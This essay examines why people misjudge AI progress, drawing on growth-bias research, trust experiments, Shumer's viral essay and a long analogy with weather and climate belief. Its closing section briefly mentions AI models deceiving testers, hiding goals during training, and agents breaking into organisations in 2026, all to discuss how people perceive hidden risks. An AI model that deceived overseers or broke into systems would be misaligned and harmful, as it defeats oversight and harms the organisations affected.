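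All three groups expected slower progress than the trend implied. The horizon would grow from 1.5 to 8 hours by early 2027 if it doubled every four months, or by about September 2027 if it doubled every seven. Forecasting a later date is a mistake only if the growth continues.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth. It extrapolates that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. A person could understand compounding and still reject that figure, since a system that can do tasks 5,000 times as long isn't necessarily 5,000 times as capable. The paper also says it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

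People who expect slower AI progress aren't necessarily less worried about it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public gave the latest date for eight-hour tasks and was also the least hopeful. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Convincing people that AI is improving faster than they think might therefore add to a worry that many already have for other reasons.

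The experts also gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, their median forecast for the year is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. The institute set a high bar for AGI. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Even so, many experts agree with members of the public who think AGI is decades away.

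### Experts underestimate AI too

*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* says that political decision makers grossly underestimate exponential growth, just as laypeople do, and that people are overconfident about their estimates. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that researchers have found the same bias even among people with an advanced education in mathematics.

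Knowing about the bias doesn't protect people much from it. At the end of their experiment, Schonger and Sele asked the students how they thought most others had answered the question about fast growth. Among those who had seen daily growth rates, 83% thought most others had answered too low, yet 90% had answered too low themselves.

AI experts have also underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in mid-2021. Professional superforecasters predicted how well AI would do on two tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). Progress was faster than they predicted. In a follow-up contest for 2023, the forecasters were too low again, and AI experts were even further off.

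More recent revisions have also mostly been upward. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The public's average, already the lowest, rose the least, perhaps because fewer members of the public had followed the year's results.

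Experts can underestimate AI progress even when they account for compounding. Cotra calculated her forecast for 2026 by compounding a long-run growth rate, but the forecast was too low because AI then improved faster than that rate.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows specialists changing their minds for similar reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Within three months, he moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group stresses that it revises its forecasts in both directions. Exponential growth bias would always make its dates too late, so if some prove too early, the group must be making other errors, such as misjudging how fast AI is improving or which tasks will be difficult for it.

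## Judging AI by its visible mistakes

Exponential growth bias only affects people who think about growth. Someone who has just watched a chatbot fail at something easy may see no reason to, because the failure seems to show the limits of what AI can do. Experiments have found that people do reason this way, although a single failure usually has a modest effect. People also overestimate AI after seeing it do something hard.

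### From an error to a verdict

ChatGPT has passed a Wharton business school course in operations management. It has also failed to count the r's in "strawberry". Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, give both examples. Someone who had seen only the miscount might reason like this:

1. The chatbot got an easy question wrong.
2. Whatever is easy for people is easy for AI.
3. So harder tasks must be beyond it.

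The second step works well for people but not for AI, whose abilities are uneven. An adult who couldn't count the letters in a word would be very unlikely to pass a business course. But a language model takes in text as chunks that often contain several letters, so it finds counting letters awkward for a reason unrelated to operations management.

To reject a trend-based claim, a person must also assume that AI won't soon be able to do what it can't do today, and she may not notice that assumption. If AI can't count letters, the idea that it will take over research within a few years may sound too silly to examine.

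### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the second step directly. They gave 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, to people recruited online and to ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67% right on average and ChatGPT got 82%. The questions people found hard were not reliably the ones ChatGPT got wrong.

They then paid 911 other people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict the answers of a randomly chosen person. The people predicting ChatGPT expected it to struggle where humans struggle. On average, they gave it about an 86% chance of correctly answering a question that everyone gets right and about a 54% chance on one that nobody gets right. They overestimated ChatGPT on the easy questions and greatly underestimated it on the hard ones.

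As problems got harder, people's expectations fell about twice as steeply for humans as for ChatGPT, which might suggest that people only half believed the second step. Dreyfuss and Raux think part of the gap arises because people consider machines better at mathematics in general. When they compared the ChatGPT group with the most optimistic tenth of the group asked about humans, the two slopes were almost the same.

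Each participant also saw how ChatGPT (or the person) had done on a different question and could then revise the prediction. As the step-by-step account implies, ChatGPT's failures lowered expectations more when the question was easy for people, but the difference was small. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that failing a question that 9% of people get wrong lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than failing one that 77% get wrong. Difficulty mattered more after a success, since getting a very hard question right raised expectations about 13 points more than getting a very easy one right. People who judge AI by human standards can therefore overrate it as well as underrate it, depending on what they see.

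Dreyfuss and Raux found a larger effect in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. The answers were all equally useless, but some mistakes were more understandable than others. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, explaining where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than recommending brands of baby food.

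Parents who saw the bizarre kind of mistake lowered their estimate of Dewey's performance by 80% more than those who saw the understandable kind. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some articles, 39% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the second. Afterwards 1.3% of the first group used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second, but those are only about 6 and 15 people. Parents who rated Dewey's answers found most of them very useful, so a strange mistake did not mean that the chatbot was bad.

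The tendency extends beyond right and wrong answers. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their predictions were substantially closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

### How far one failure spreads

To judge AI in general by one failure, people have to let it lower their expectations about everything else AI does. Most failures didn't have this effect in the largest study of the question, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024). The researchers collected 18,972 examples of people generalising from one answer to another, with questions from 79 kinds of test. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed AI model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. When the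 researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change it.

Vafa and colleagues then focused on pairs of questions that were likely to change people's minds, and trained a language model to predict when that would happen. For random pairs, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so failures had more influence than successes. In one of their examples, people were more likely to revise their expectations about a complex chemistry question after a model got a basic question about colour wrong, but mostly not after it got the colour question right. Vafa and colleagues warn that such examples don't hold universally.

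People also generalised too far from successes. Participants who saw Llama-2, an open model from Meta, keep track of players swapping positions in a football puzzle became more confident that it could solve an almost identical puzzle, which it could not. Of the eight models in the study, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally. But people were too confident in GPT-4, so it matched their expectations worst when the researchers assumed that people would use a model only if they were 99% sure it would answer correctly.

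Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested a situation similar to the holiday plan with the trains. They had 240 people use one AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and scripted its answers to control its accuracy at each task. Participants carried their opinions over from one task to the next. For every 10 points lower they rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points lower at the start of the next. If a holiday plan lowered someone's rating by 20 points, they might therefore rate the AI 6 to 8 points lower on grammar before it had checked a sentence.

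Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict. Someone who doesn't know how an AI system works can sensibly guess that a system that is unreliable with trains will be somewhat unreliable on other tasks, and a discount of a third isn't obviously too large.

They also compared how people revised their opinions within a task with what Bayes' theorem prescribes. People moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. If that is typical, most people are slow to change their minds about AI, so they don't condemn it after one failure, and their old impressions, good or bad, last longer.

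### Losing confidence after an error

Psychologists were studying how people react to machine errors well before chatbots. The best-known work, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. Participants predicted how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether to bet a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in every study, with human errors 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and nearly twice as large for the airline rankings.

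Four of the studies varied whether people watched the model make forecasts before they chose. In all four, people who had watched it were less likely to bet on it. In three, this was clearly true even of people who had seen the model beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the airline study with 1,036 people and found the same result. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.75 among people who had seen no forecasts and 3.34 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own errors made little difference to people's confidence in themselves, which was 2.92 without practice and 2.78 with it.

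Some of that loss of confidence is learning, because people had expected far too much. In the repeated airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only 6. People who had seen it perform expected 15, which was more realistic but still too high. People learned proportionally about as much from their own mistakes. Their expectations of themselves fell from 17 states to 8 once they had tried the task, when the true figure was 2.

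People can also refuse to rely on a system they think is capable. In the same study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked at people who considered the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right. Of those who had not seen it perform, 63% bet on it. Of those who had, only 55% did, and the other 45% bet on themselves. Similarly, someone can refuse to let AI plan her holiday and still think it capable enough to be dangerous.

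Researchers disagree about how often people distrust algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, though they acknowledge influential evidence that people turn to humans after seeing an algorithm err. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that assuming tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI could explain some of the conflict, since it leads people to trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

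*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with generative AI. In it, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each one it drew successfully.

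More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. But bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthis and colleagues had predicted a clear difference and registered that prediction in advance.

People also reacted less to the errors than one might expect. Someone who took the failure rate at face value and cared only about expected winnings would bid up to 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five in ten, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was 6 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may also have doubted their own ability. Still, it fits the finding by Biswas and colleagues that people change their minds too slowly.

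Easy errors mattered for the mathematics questions and the parenting advice but not for the diagrams, perhaps because the diagram errors weren't embarrassing enough. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row and the most complex had seven with a fork, so even the hard ones were within most people's abilities. Getting a three-box diagram wrong may look like an ordinary slip, whereas answering a question about car seats with advice on baby food looks like total confusion. The diagram experiment also made the pattern of errors easy to see, and people may not mind a strange pattern if they can predict it.

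Easy errors may still matter to some people. In a follow-up analysis that Anthis and colleagues call exploratory, the effect seemed concentrated among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. Those participants may know AI mainly from its mistakes, but the result should be tested in another experiment before anyone relies on it.

### What a shared failure is worth

How much should a failure change someone's mind? Suppose an AI system is either strong or weak, and you don't know which. A strong system fails 10% of trick questions and a weak one fails 40%. You ask it one trick question, chosen at random, and it fails. Bayes' theorem then tells you how to update the odds:

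$$\frac{P(\text{weak} \mid \text{failure})}{P(\text{strong} \mid \text{failure})} = \frac{0.4}{0.1} \times \frac{P(\text{weak})}{P(\text{strong})}$$

The failure is four times as likely if the system is weak as if it is strong. If you started with even odds, you should now be 80% sure that the system is weak, so it's reasonable to take your own bad experience seriously. But if you had good reason to be 90% sure that it was strong, you should still be 69% sure that it is.

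Now suppose that you never try the system yourself. Instead, 50 people each ask it one trick question, and they only post about it when it fails. The chance that at least one of $n$ people sees a failure is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

where $q$ is the failure rate. With 50 people and a strong system, this is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%.

| People who each ask a question | Chance of at least one failure, strong system | Chance of at least one failure, weak system | Odds in favour of "weak" after a shared failure |
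|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 41% | 92% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 88% | Over 99.9% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | 1.005 to 1 |

You would almost certainly see a failure in your feed whichever kind of system it was, so seeing one is almost no evidence of which kind it is. If you started at 50%, seeing one would justify moving only to about 50.1%.

You could learn a lot from the number of failures. If all 50 people reported their results and the system had failed five times, the odds that it was strong would be more than 80,000 to one. But people who post a screenshot of a failure rarely mention how many good answers they or anyone else got first.

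The same arithmetic applies to successes. A system that succeeds one time in ten has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, so an impressive demonstration means little if the company chose it from many attempts.

Unlike the 50 results in this example, the AI failures people see online may not be independent. If thousands of people ask the same model the same question, the failures they see are closer to one failure than to thousands. That failure isn't randomly selected either, because people look for questions that AI gets wrong and forget the ones it gets right.

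A failed question, whether your own or one in your feed, doesn't show how fast the system is changing. If its failure rate fell from 40% to 10% in a year, at least one of the 50 people would almost certainly see a failure in both years, and your feed would look much the same. Even if the rate fell to 1%, a group of 500 people would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. Chatbots have many millions of users, so people will keep posting screenshots of embarrassing mistakes even if AI improves very quickly, just as there are still cold weeks in a warming climate.

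### What happened to the strawberry question

In the summer of 2024, people shared screenshots of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, miscounting the r's in "strawberry" as two, and the error became a popular example of AI's stupidity. That September, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering and could count all three r's.

The screenshots of AI failing the strawberry question circulated during a period of rapid growth, in which time horizons rose tenfold from GPT-4 to o1. Someone who followed AI only through that question would have seen it fail for most of that period and then suddenly succeed, with no sign of a steady exponential.

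The later success isn't strong evidence of progress either. By then the question was famous, and a company could easily train its next model to answer it. A fairer test would use words that nobody had joked about. In 2026, Anthis and colleagues still listed counting letters in common words among the things that AI systems can get wrong. Even if this weakness persists, it's hard to see how it would prevent an AI system from causing a catastrophe.

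### Old versions, free versions and Shumer's essay

Many people judge AI by models that are no longer the best. Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, made this a central point of an essay he posted on X on 10 February 2026. It had 73 million views within two days by X's count, though *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) says that count is not always reliable. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), a version shortened by Fortune, tells readers who tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024 and weren't impressed that they were right at the time. It says those models made things up and were "genuinely limited", but that the current ones are unrecognisable.

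Shumer also says that the free versions are more than a year behind what paying customers get, and that judging AI by them is like judging smartphones by a flip phone. Even paying customers may not see the best model, because the apps often default to a faster, weaker one.

Shumer doesn't measure this gap, but METR's time horizons suggest how much a year can matter. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models he recommended, had a horizon 18 times as long as that of o1, which was only 14 months older. METR mostly tests software work, so someone who uses a chatbot for recipes might notice much less of a difference. The gap between free and paid versions changes whenever a company gives away a better model. Even paying subscribers can't use internal models, such as the three in METR's study of Anthropic.

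A bad experience with an old chatbot may lower someone's expectations of a new one, even from another company. Biswas and colleagues describe earlier research by Richardson and others, who called this the "one bad apple" effect. After one algorithm performed poorly, people were less willing to use unrelated ones. Anyone who reacts that way is unlikely to pay $20 a month to find out whether AI has improved.

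Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically how such a person can stay wrong indefinitely. In their model, a firm learns how good AI is only by using it. If the firm starts out pessimistic enough to avoid AI completely, it sees no new evidence and has no reason to change its mind. When AI improves over time in the model, firms that judge it by how hard tasks are for people adopt it later than they should, then use it even for tasks that people do better. If the public behaves like these firms, it may go from dismissing AI to trusting it too much.

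Shumer's critics mostly didn't defend the old chatbots. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agree that AI can do long, complex tasks at record speed, but call Shumer's tone and his other conclusions irresponsible. They accept his account of what AI can do now but reject what he says will follow from it. In *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, Brown complains that nobody in the industry "speaks normie".

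The most important objection here comes from Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, which calls Shumer's evidence "almost entirely personal". Shumer says that he describes an app, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to find it finished and usually perfect. He also reports that a managing partner at a large law firm finds AI as useful as a team of associates. These are single observations used to support a general claim, which is also the weakness of the friend's story about the trains. They aren't a random sample either, because Shumer runs an AI company and the lawyers who contacted him for advice had already tried AI and liked it.

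Pavón also objects to Shumer's comparison with February 2020, when few people expected COVID to disrupt their lives within weeks. He writes that nobody needed a 5,000-word essay to be convinced the virus was real, and that AI has to get through markets, regulation and company purchasing rules before it changes much. The second point is a good reason to expect AI's effects to arrive more slowly than its abilities. The first is less convincing, because the Swiss students who badly underestimated infections in March 2020 could have benefited from an explanation.

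Some of Shumer's predictions go further than the measurements. He writes that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks between March and October 2026 but still failed more than half the time. Shumer also says AI gets better at everything at once, although METR has found that work requiring judgement lags behind.

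His advice is to pay for the best model and spend an hour a day trying it on real work. This would correct an outdated idea of what AI can do now, but one evening with a new model, however impressive, can't show how AI is changing. To see a change, the friend with the holiday plan could save the request that failed and give it to the best available model every six months. She would also need a few dozen other requests, including some that worked the first time, so that her results didn't depend on a single request about trains.

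## Local weather and belief in climate change

Climate change is the best-studied case of people judging a long trend by what they have just experienced. In surveys, people believe in global warming slightly more on warm days than on cold ones. Personal experience is probably a better guide to AI than to the climate, because AI is changing much faster.

### The senator's snowball

On 26 February 2015 James Inhofe, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Senate's environment committee, took a snowball out of a plastic bag on the Senate floor. The Washington Times (2015) quotes him complaining that "we keep hearing that 2014 has been the warmest year on record", then saying the snowball came from just outside, where it was very cold. Janik, writing in Time, recalls that Inhofe's family had built an igloo after a storm in 2010 and named it after Al Gore, the former vice president and environmentalist.

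The snowball doesn't rebut the claim about 2014, because snow in 2015 can't change the previous year's average temperature. Inhofe presumably meant that the world isn't warming at all. But that is a claim about the whole planet, and NOAA's *Global Climate Report* (2015), from the US agency that tracks weather and oceans, ranks February 2015 as the second warmest of 136 Februaries on record. The eastern half of the contiguous United States, which covers less than 1% of the Earth's surface, was colder than average that month, while the west had record warmth.

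A warmer climate still has cold days. Suppose February days in some city average 4°C, with a standard deviation of 5°C. About 21% of them are below freezing. If the city warms by 1°C, the share falls to about 16%. A random day is therefore only 1.3 times as likely to be freezing without the warming as with it, so one freezing day is very weak evidence against warming. Inhofe's example is even weaker because he could wait for snow, and almost every winter would have at least one freezing day in either climate.

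Senator Sheldon Whitehouse replied that his colleagues could believe NASA, the Navy and every major American scientific society, or they could believe the senator with the snowball. In *Climate Skeptic Senator Burned after Snowball Stunt*, Mirsky considers this a rebuttal. It is a good reason to trust the scientists, but it doesn't explain why a snowball is poor evidence against climate change.

People who accept climate change make the same mistake. A commentary published by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, points out that 2015 and each of the next seven years were among the warmest on record, which is a good answer to Inhofe. But it adds that a snowball would have been hard to find in Washington the previous winter, and one mild winter in one city is no better evidence than one cold day.

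### Warm days and cold days

In *Local Warming* (2011), Li, Johnson and Zaval asked people in the United States and Australia how convinced they were that global warming was happening, how much they worried about it, and whether that day was warmer or colder than usual. The three studies had about 1,200 participants in total.

Live Science's *Today's Weather Affects Attitudes on Global Warming* reports two studies. In one study of 582 people, those who thought the day was much warmer than usual scored about one point higher on a four-point scale, for both belief in global warming and worry about it, than those who thought it was much colder. In the other, 251 people could give part of their fee to a charity that works on global warming. 63% of those who thought the day was much warmer than usual donated, compared with 24% of those who thought it was much colder. The average gift was $2.04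 in the first group and 48 cents in the second.

A one-point gap is large on this scale, on which Democrats and Republicans differ by 1.5 points, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some People's Climate Beliefs Shift With Weather*. But the one-point gap is between people at the two temperature extremes, and most days are neither much warmer nor much colder than usual.

People who worry about warming might also be quicker to call a day warm. Li and colleagues tried to rule this out with instrumental variable regression, which looks for variation in one thing that the other could not have caused, and concluded that the temperature was affecting the beliefs. Sambrook, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2021) are less sure. In *The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs in Shaping Climate Change Perceptions*, they say that studies can't establish a cause when they ask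 people about the weather and their beliefs at the same time.

Larger datasets suggest a weaker effect. Across 17 papers with about 83,000 participants, each extra degree Celsius raised worry about climate change by 1.2%. If that effect is linear, a day 10°C warmer than usual would raise worry by about 12%. The effect was larger for temperatures over longer periods, and it was smaller on people's actions than on their beliefs.

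Some studies find that local weather has hardly any effect on belief in climate change. *Tracking Public Beliefs About Anthropogenic Climate Change* uses New Hampshire surveys with interviews on 217 days between 2010 and 2015. Unusual temperatures on the day of the interview had a weak effect on belief, which appeared in some subsets of the data but not others. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* covers 1,605 people and the summer heat of 2022. Those who had lived through more record-breaking days were more likely to say that the heat had got worse, but no more likely to believe in climate change.

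### Answering an easier question

Li and colleagues explain their result by attribute substitution, which means answering an easy question in place of a hard one. Whether the planet is warming depends on decades of measurements from thousands of places, while anyone can tell without effort whether today is warm. They compare the substitution to someone who is asked about the national economy and checks how much money is in her wallet.

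Zaval and colleagues (2014) tested several explanations, and Live Science's *Why Weather Affects Climate Change Belief* describes the experiments. They first suspected the word "warming", which might make people think about temperature. They gave 686 people surveys that differed only in whether they said "global warming" or "climate change", and the day's weather mattered equally in both. Next they considered that people might not know the difference between weather and climate. Half of another 330 people read a paragraph that explained it, but the weather influenced them just as much. (With a sample that small, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.)

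Zaval and colleagues then tested whether a hot day brings other hot days to mind and makes them seem more common than they were. They had 300 people unscramble sentences about heat, cold or something neutral, and those who got the heat sentences became more concerned about global warming. People who thought the current day was unusually warm also believed that more days in the past year had been warm.

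*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated well-known psychology experiments in many places, found no effect when it reran the scrambled-sentence experiment. FORRT's *How warm days increase belief in global warming*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the original difference as 0.31 standard deviations and the new one as −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.03. Reading about heat therefore almost certainly has little or no effect on people's concern.

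The scrambled sentences exposed people only to words, so real heat may still affect belief. But after the failed replication, we can no longer rely on the one experiment in which Zaval and colleagues changed what came to people's minds and saw their concern change. The answers about the past year are weaker evidence, because people in a warm year are more likely both to be asked on a warm day and to remember many other warm days, and those memories could be accurate. Substitution is still a plausible explanation, but these experiments don't show how it works.

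### Remembering the weather you expect

Beliefs about climate change can also affect what weather people think they have had. Sambrook and colleagues describe a national survey by Howe and Leiserowitz after a 2010 heatwave in the United States. In the affected places, people who were doubtful or dismissive about climate change were 27% less likely to report a warmer summer than normal.

This seems to happen more with temperature than with other weather. In surveys from Norway and the United States, people's beliefs about climate were much less connected to what they remembered of rain, floods and droughts. This may be because people associate "global warming" mainly with heat. People with strong opinions on either side were also more likely than others to interpret their experiences in ways that strengthened those opinions.

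People who accept climate change and people who doubt it don't necessarily make equal errors about local weather. *Local Climate Experts* (Bloodhart, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) cites research in which people convinced of climate change were more likely to remember local warming, and to remember it accurately. Expecting a trend helps a person notice a real one, but it would also make her more likely to imagine one that didn't exist.

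Something similar could happen with AI. Someone who thinks chatbots are useless may remember the timetable a chatbot got wrong and forget the letter it wrote well, while an enthusiast may do the reverse. Either could then cite personal experience as evidence, even though their opinion had influenced which experiences they remembered.

People can still learn about a slow trend from experience if they have enough of it and a reason to pay attention. Bloodhart and colleagues mention farmers in Burkina Faso who detected changes in rainfall over up to thirty years. In *Multilevel predictors of climate change beliefs in Africa*, González and Sánchez (2022) analysed surveys of more than 45,000 people in 33 countries. The best predictor of whether people thought climate change was making life worse in their country was whether they thought farming conditions had deteriorated. Temperature and rainfall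 over the previous 12 months, compared with 1961–1990, also helped predict whether people believed that humans cause climate change.

### The shifting baseline

People may miss a trend because they keep revising what they consider normal, which is called a shifting baseline. Moore and colleagues (2019) measured this using social media posts about the weather, and estimated that the weather people treat as normal reflects roughly the last two to eight years. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* summarises their finding that people remarked on extreme temperatures less as these became familiar, but that the heat made their posts no less negative.

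A simple model shows how much this could hide. If the temperature rises by $r$ degrees a year and people compare the present with the weather of $L$ years ago, then after $t$ years the warming they notice is

$$rt - r(t-L) = rL$$

The amount of warming people notice doesn't depend on $t$. At 0.02°C a year with a five-year lag, they notice 0.1°C, even after a century in which the temperature has risen by 2°C.

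A shifting baseline would hide AI progress less easily, because the progress compounds. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, people who compared new models with those from a year earlier would always see an eightfold increase. People who got used to new models within two months would see an increase of only about 1.4-fold. A shifting baseline could therefore hide much of AI's growth only from people who adapt very quickly, or whose own tasks don't show the difference.

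No study seems to measure how fast people adapt to AI. The experts Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observe that startling abilities soon seem unremarkable, but they have no measurement to support this. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Americans who found AI's progress faster than they had expected far outnumbered those who found it slower. The two groups would probably be closer in size if people's expectations had fully caught up with the pace of change. But a single poll can't show whether people are becoming harder to surprise. To find out, researchers could ask the same question every six months, or count how many posts about each new model express surprise at what it can do.

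A person's baseline can also stay the same. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 may still think of that year's models as normal, so a current one might astonish her.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Climate scientists have much better data than researchers who track AI progress. NOAA's global temperature record begins in 1880, according to its *Monthly Report Summary Information* (2015), whereas METR's trend starts with models from 2019. A degree means the same thing in every year and place, but a time horizon depends on which tasks METR chose. Scientists also know why carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they have no similarly strong theory for predicting how long AI's time horizon will keep doubling.

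Whitehouse answered Inhofe's snowball by citing every major scientific society in the country. That reply would not work well for AI risk either, because AI experts disagree about how fast AI is improving and where it will lead. Unlike Inhofe, someone who doubts an AI forecast may have many experts on her side.

AI progress is easier to notice from personal experience than climate change because it is faster. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks from 23% in March to 46% in October. Someone who gave them 30 independent tasks in each month would have seen a higher score in October about 96% of the time. To detect 0.2°C of warming over a decade as reliably, from daily temperatures with a standard deviation of 5°C, they would have to average nearly 5,000 days at each end. That is more days than the decade contains, and in practice they would need even more because warm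 days tend to follow one another.

A person can't feel the climate change, but she could plausibly see AI improve within a year if she kept a record. A single bad answer is still weak evidence against that trend, as a snowball is against global warming. Unlike the snowball, the answer may also be out of date, since many people use old models.

The climate research still gives good reason to expect people to substitute their own experience for a trend, even when they know the difference. The friend with the holiday plan may understand that one muddled timetable doesn't measure progress and still find it hard to take the doubling seriously. But a day's weather has only a small effect on average, which fits the experiments in which a single AI failure usually changed people's minds only a little.

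Experience can also lead people to accept a warning, but belief gained that way may not last. A person who accepts that AI is dangerous because of one astonishing demonstration is substituting a single experience for evidence of a trend, as people do when they accept global warming because it is hot out. She may change her mind the next time a chatbot makes an obvious mistake.

People harmed by a trend may still not believe in it, because they have to connect the harm to the trend. Sambrook and colleagues describe early British research in which flood victims were no more concerned about climate change than anyone else, and blamed the flooding on local causes such as road resurfacing. After the floods of 2013–14, victims did see climate change as a greater threat, but only those who blamed it for the flooding supported measures to limit climate change. Similarly, a translator who loses her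 job to AI could blame her employer for cutting costs and not change her mind about how fast AI is improving.

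## Hidden risks and the incidents of 2026

Some warnings about AI concern hidden behaviour rather than a growth trend. A researcher may say that a model deceived its testers, for example, and outsiders can't check. People find such claims hard to believe partly because they can't remember anything similar, although an unfamiliar danger can also be especially frightening. In the summer of 2026, some hidden behaviour became news when AI agents broke into real organisations. Americans' concern about AI was already rising, and the few polls that repeated a question found little sudden change.

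### No examples to remember

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call availability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in *Availability* (1973) by asking 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, probably because words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place.

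Availability affects how people judge danger too. In the 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how often people died from various causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, but disease killed about 15 times as many. Accidents get into the news far more often than deaths from disease.

Most people can recall examples of a model hiding its intentions during training only from films. Films make the idea easier to picture, but they can make a true report sound like fiction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Guardian analysis from September in which Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues. She may be right about priorities, but a report is no more or less likely to be true because it resembles a film.

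A risk can also seem less likely because it is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. When the symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, those students thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. When the symptoms were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver, the students who tried to imagine them thought they were less likely to catch it. A language model picking up a hidden goal in training is probably hard to imagine too. Still, this is one old experiment about a disease, and the effect may be weaker for AI.

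Hidden AI behaviour is also very psychologically distant, meaning that it feels unlikely or far away in time, place or social relation. It happens on a company's servers, it affects strangers, and its worst consequences lie in the future. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010) that people think about distant things more abstractly.

People tend to expect even AI's ordinary effects to be worse for others than for themselves, as they did with jobs in Quinnipiac's March poll. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports that 57% of Americans in an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll called AI bad for society, while 49% called it bad for them personally. People can still believe in a risk that feels distant. Someone who lives near a geological fault, for example, can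 fully accept that an earthquake will come and hardly ever think about it.

An outsider who can't inspect a model's training has to take someone's word for what happened there. In Politico's September poll, about half of Americans thought the AI leaders issuing warnings believed their own warnings, according to SmarterArticles. Even those respondents could think the leaders were mistaken.

### Why an unknown risk can frighten people

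So far all of this suggests that people will underrate hidden risks. Slovic's later work points the other way. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he describes research in which people rated 81 hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. Most of the differences came down to two factors:

- Unknown risk is high when people can't observe the hazard, the people exposed don't know about it, the hazard is new, or its harm comes late.
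- Dread risk is high when people feel they can't control the hazard and think it could kill many people at once.

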